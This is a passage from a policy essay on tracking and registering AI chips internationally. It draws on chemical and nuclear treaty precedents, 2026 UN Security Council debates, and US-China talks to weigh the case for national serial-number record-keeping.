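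A milder form of enforcement would be to restrict access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes barring states without internationally certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly required its members to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after it came into force, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join. An import ban could work on a country that imports all its chips, but not on the United States, and less and less on China.

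The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent for a treaty on chips. It recognises five states as nuclear powers, the same five that are permanent members of the Security Council, and does not oblige them to accept IAEA inspections, although all five allow some voluntarily. A chip treaty with the same exemption would miss many of the world's largest data centres. The US Senate would also have to approve a formal treaty by a two-thirds vote before the United States could ratify it.

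### What governments were prepared to accept by December 2026

The Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023 and met again in 2024 (Arab News, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). On 23 September 2026 France convened another meeting, where heads of AI companies spoke. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced AI (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, urged governments to establish binding international frameworks (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

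According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, the American representative, Michael Kratsios, rejected "new global governance structures" and said international dialogue must not drift towards them. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more cooperation but accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead. He also objected to exclusive groups in the technology sector, and China would surely object to a supplier group led by Washington.

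Other governments were also divided. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, while Russia said that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should proceed by consensus, Xinhua reported in Chinese. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, spoke of working towards a single set of global principles and standards. He wanted governments to be able to see what AI companies were doing, which is closer to inspecting laboratories than to counting chips.

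Two days later, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a channel for informing each other of AI incidents. The two official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Neither text mentions chips. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

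Like the Iraqi mechanism, an incident channel would have governments notify each other, but only after something had gone wrong. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support.

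Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

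The American and Chinese governments were still opponents on chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the restrictions on rented computing power that Washington had announced three days before the summit. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

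A shared register would be hard to combine with these restrictions. A Chinese data centre that registered a smuggled B300 by its serial number would give American prosecutors evidence against whoever sold it. China would have good reason not to report its most important chips unless the United States relaxed the export controls or promised not to use the reports in prosecutions. The United States would be reluctant to do either, because looser controls would help a competitor and the promise would reward past smuggling.

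In the most recent American step, Trump administration officials met on 3 December with representatives of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments concern what models do, so they would not help anyone locate the chips.

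### Whether it is too early

One objection to counting AI chips is that governments have not agreed what the count is for. The notifications about Iraq helped to check its pledge on weapons, but no state has made a comparable promise about AI. An inspector who found 10,000 undeclared chips could report that the record was false, but could not say which danger the owner had created. Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That is a weaker objection to counting chips, because an official can check a serial number without understanding how an AI model works.

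Opponents can also argue that a duty to report shipments tends to become a duty to get permission, as can already happen under the American notification rule. If officials then delayed chips as the 661 Committee delayed pumps and generators, a university in Jakarta might wait months for a computer to forecast floods.

Poorer countries have further reason to worry. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the General Assembly that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN. If the states where those companies are based designed a register, they could increase their advantage by learning what everyone else was buying. The register might also give false reassurance that no chips were hidden.

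Supporters can reply that reports might make trade easier. In 1996 Italy told the Council that the mechanism would serve Iraq's interests by encouraging other states and companies to trade with Iraq again. If buyers in Malaysia or Thailand reported their chips and admitted inspectors, Washington could let more of them import without a licence, as it did under the validated end-user programme. This argument depends on the United States giving up some licensing in return, and in November 2026 it was moving towards more licensing.

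Waiting also makes monitoring harder, which is why the drafters of the Iraqi mechanism wanted it in place before sanctions ended. Companies are already buying AI chips by the million, and each year without records adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find. If the United States and China ever agreed on a limit, they would need to know how many chips existed before they could tell whether anyone was complying.

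Governments' lack of an agreed purpose is therefore a much stronger objection to foreign inspectors than to record-keeping. Each government could require its own chip sellers and data centres to record serial numbers and transfers now, and decide later whether to share the records. This would not require China to trust the US Commerce Department or the United States to accept a global regulator. But until governments exchanged the records, nobody could compare a seller's report with a foreign buyer's.
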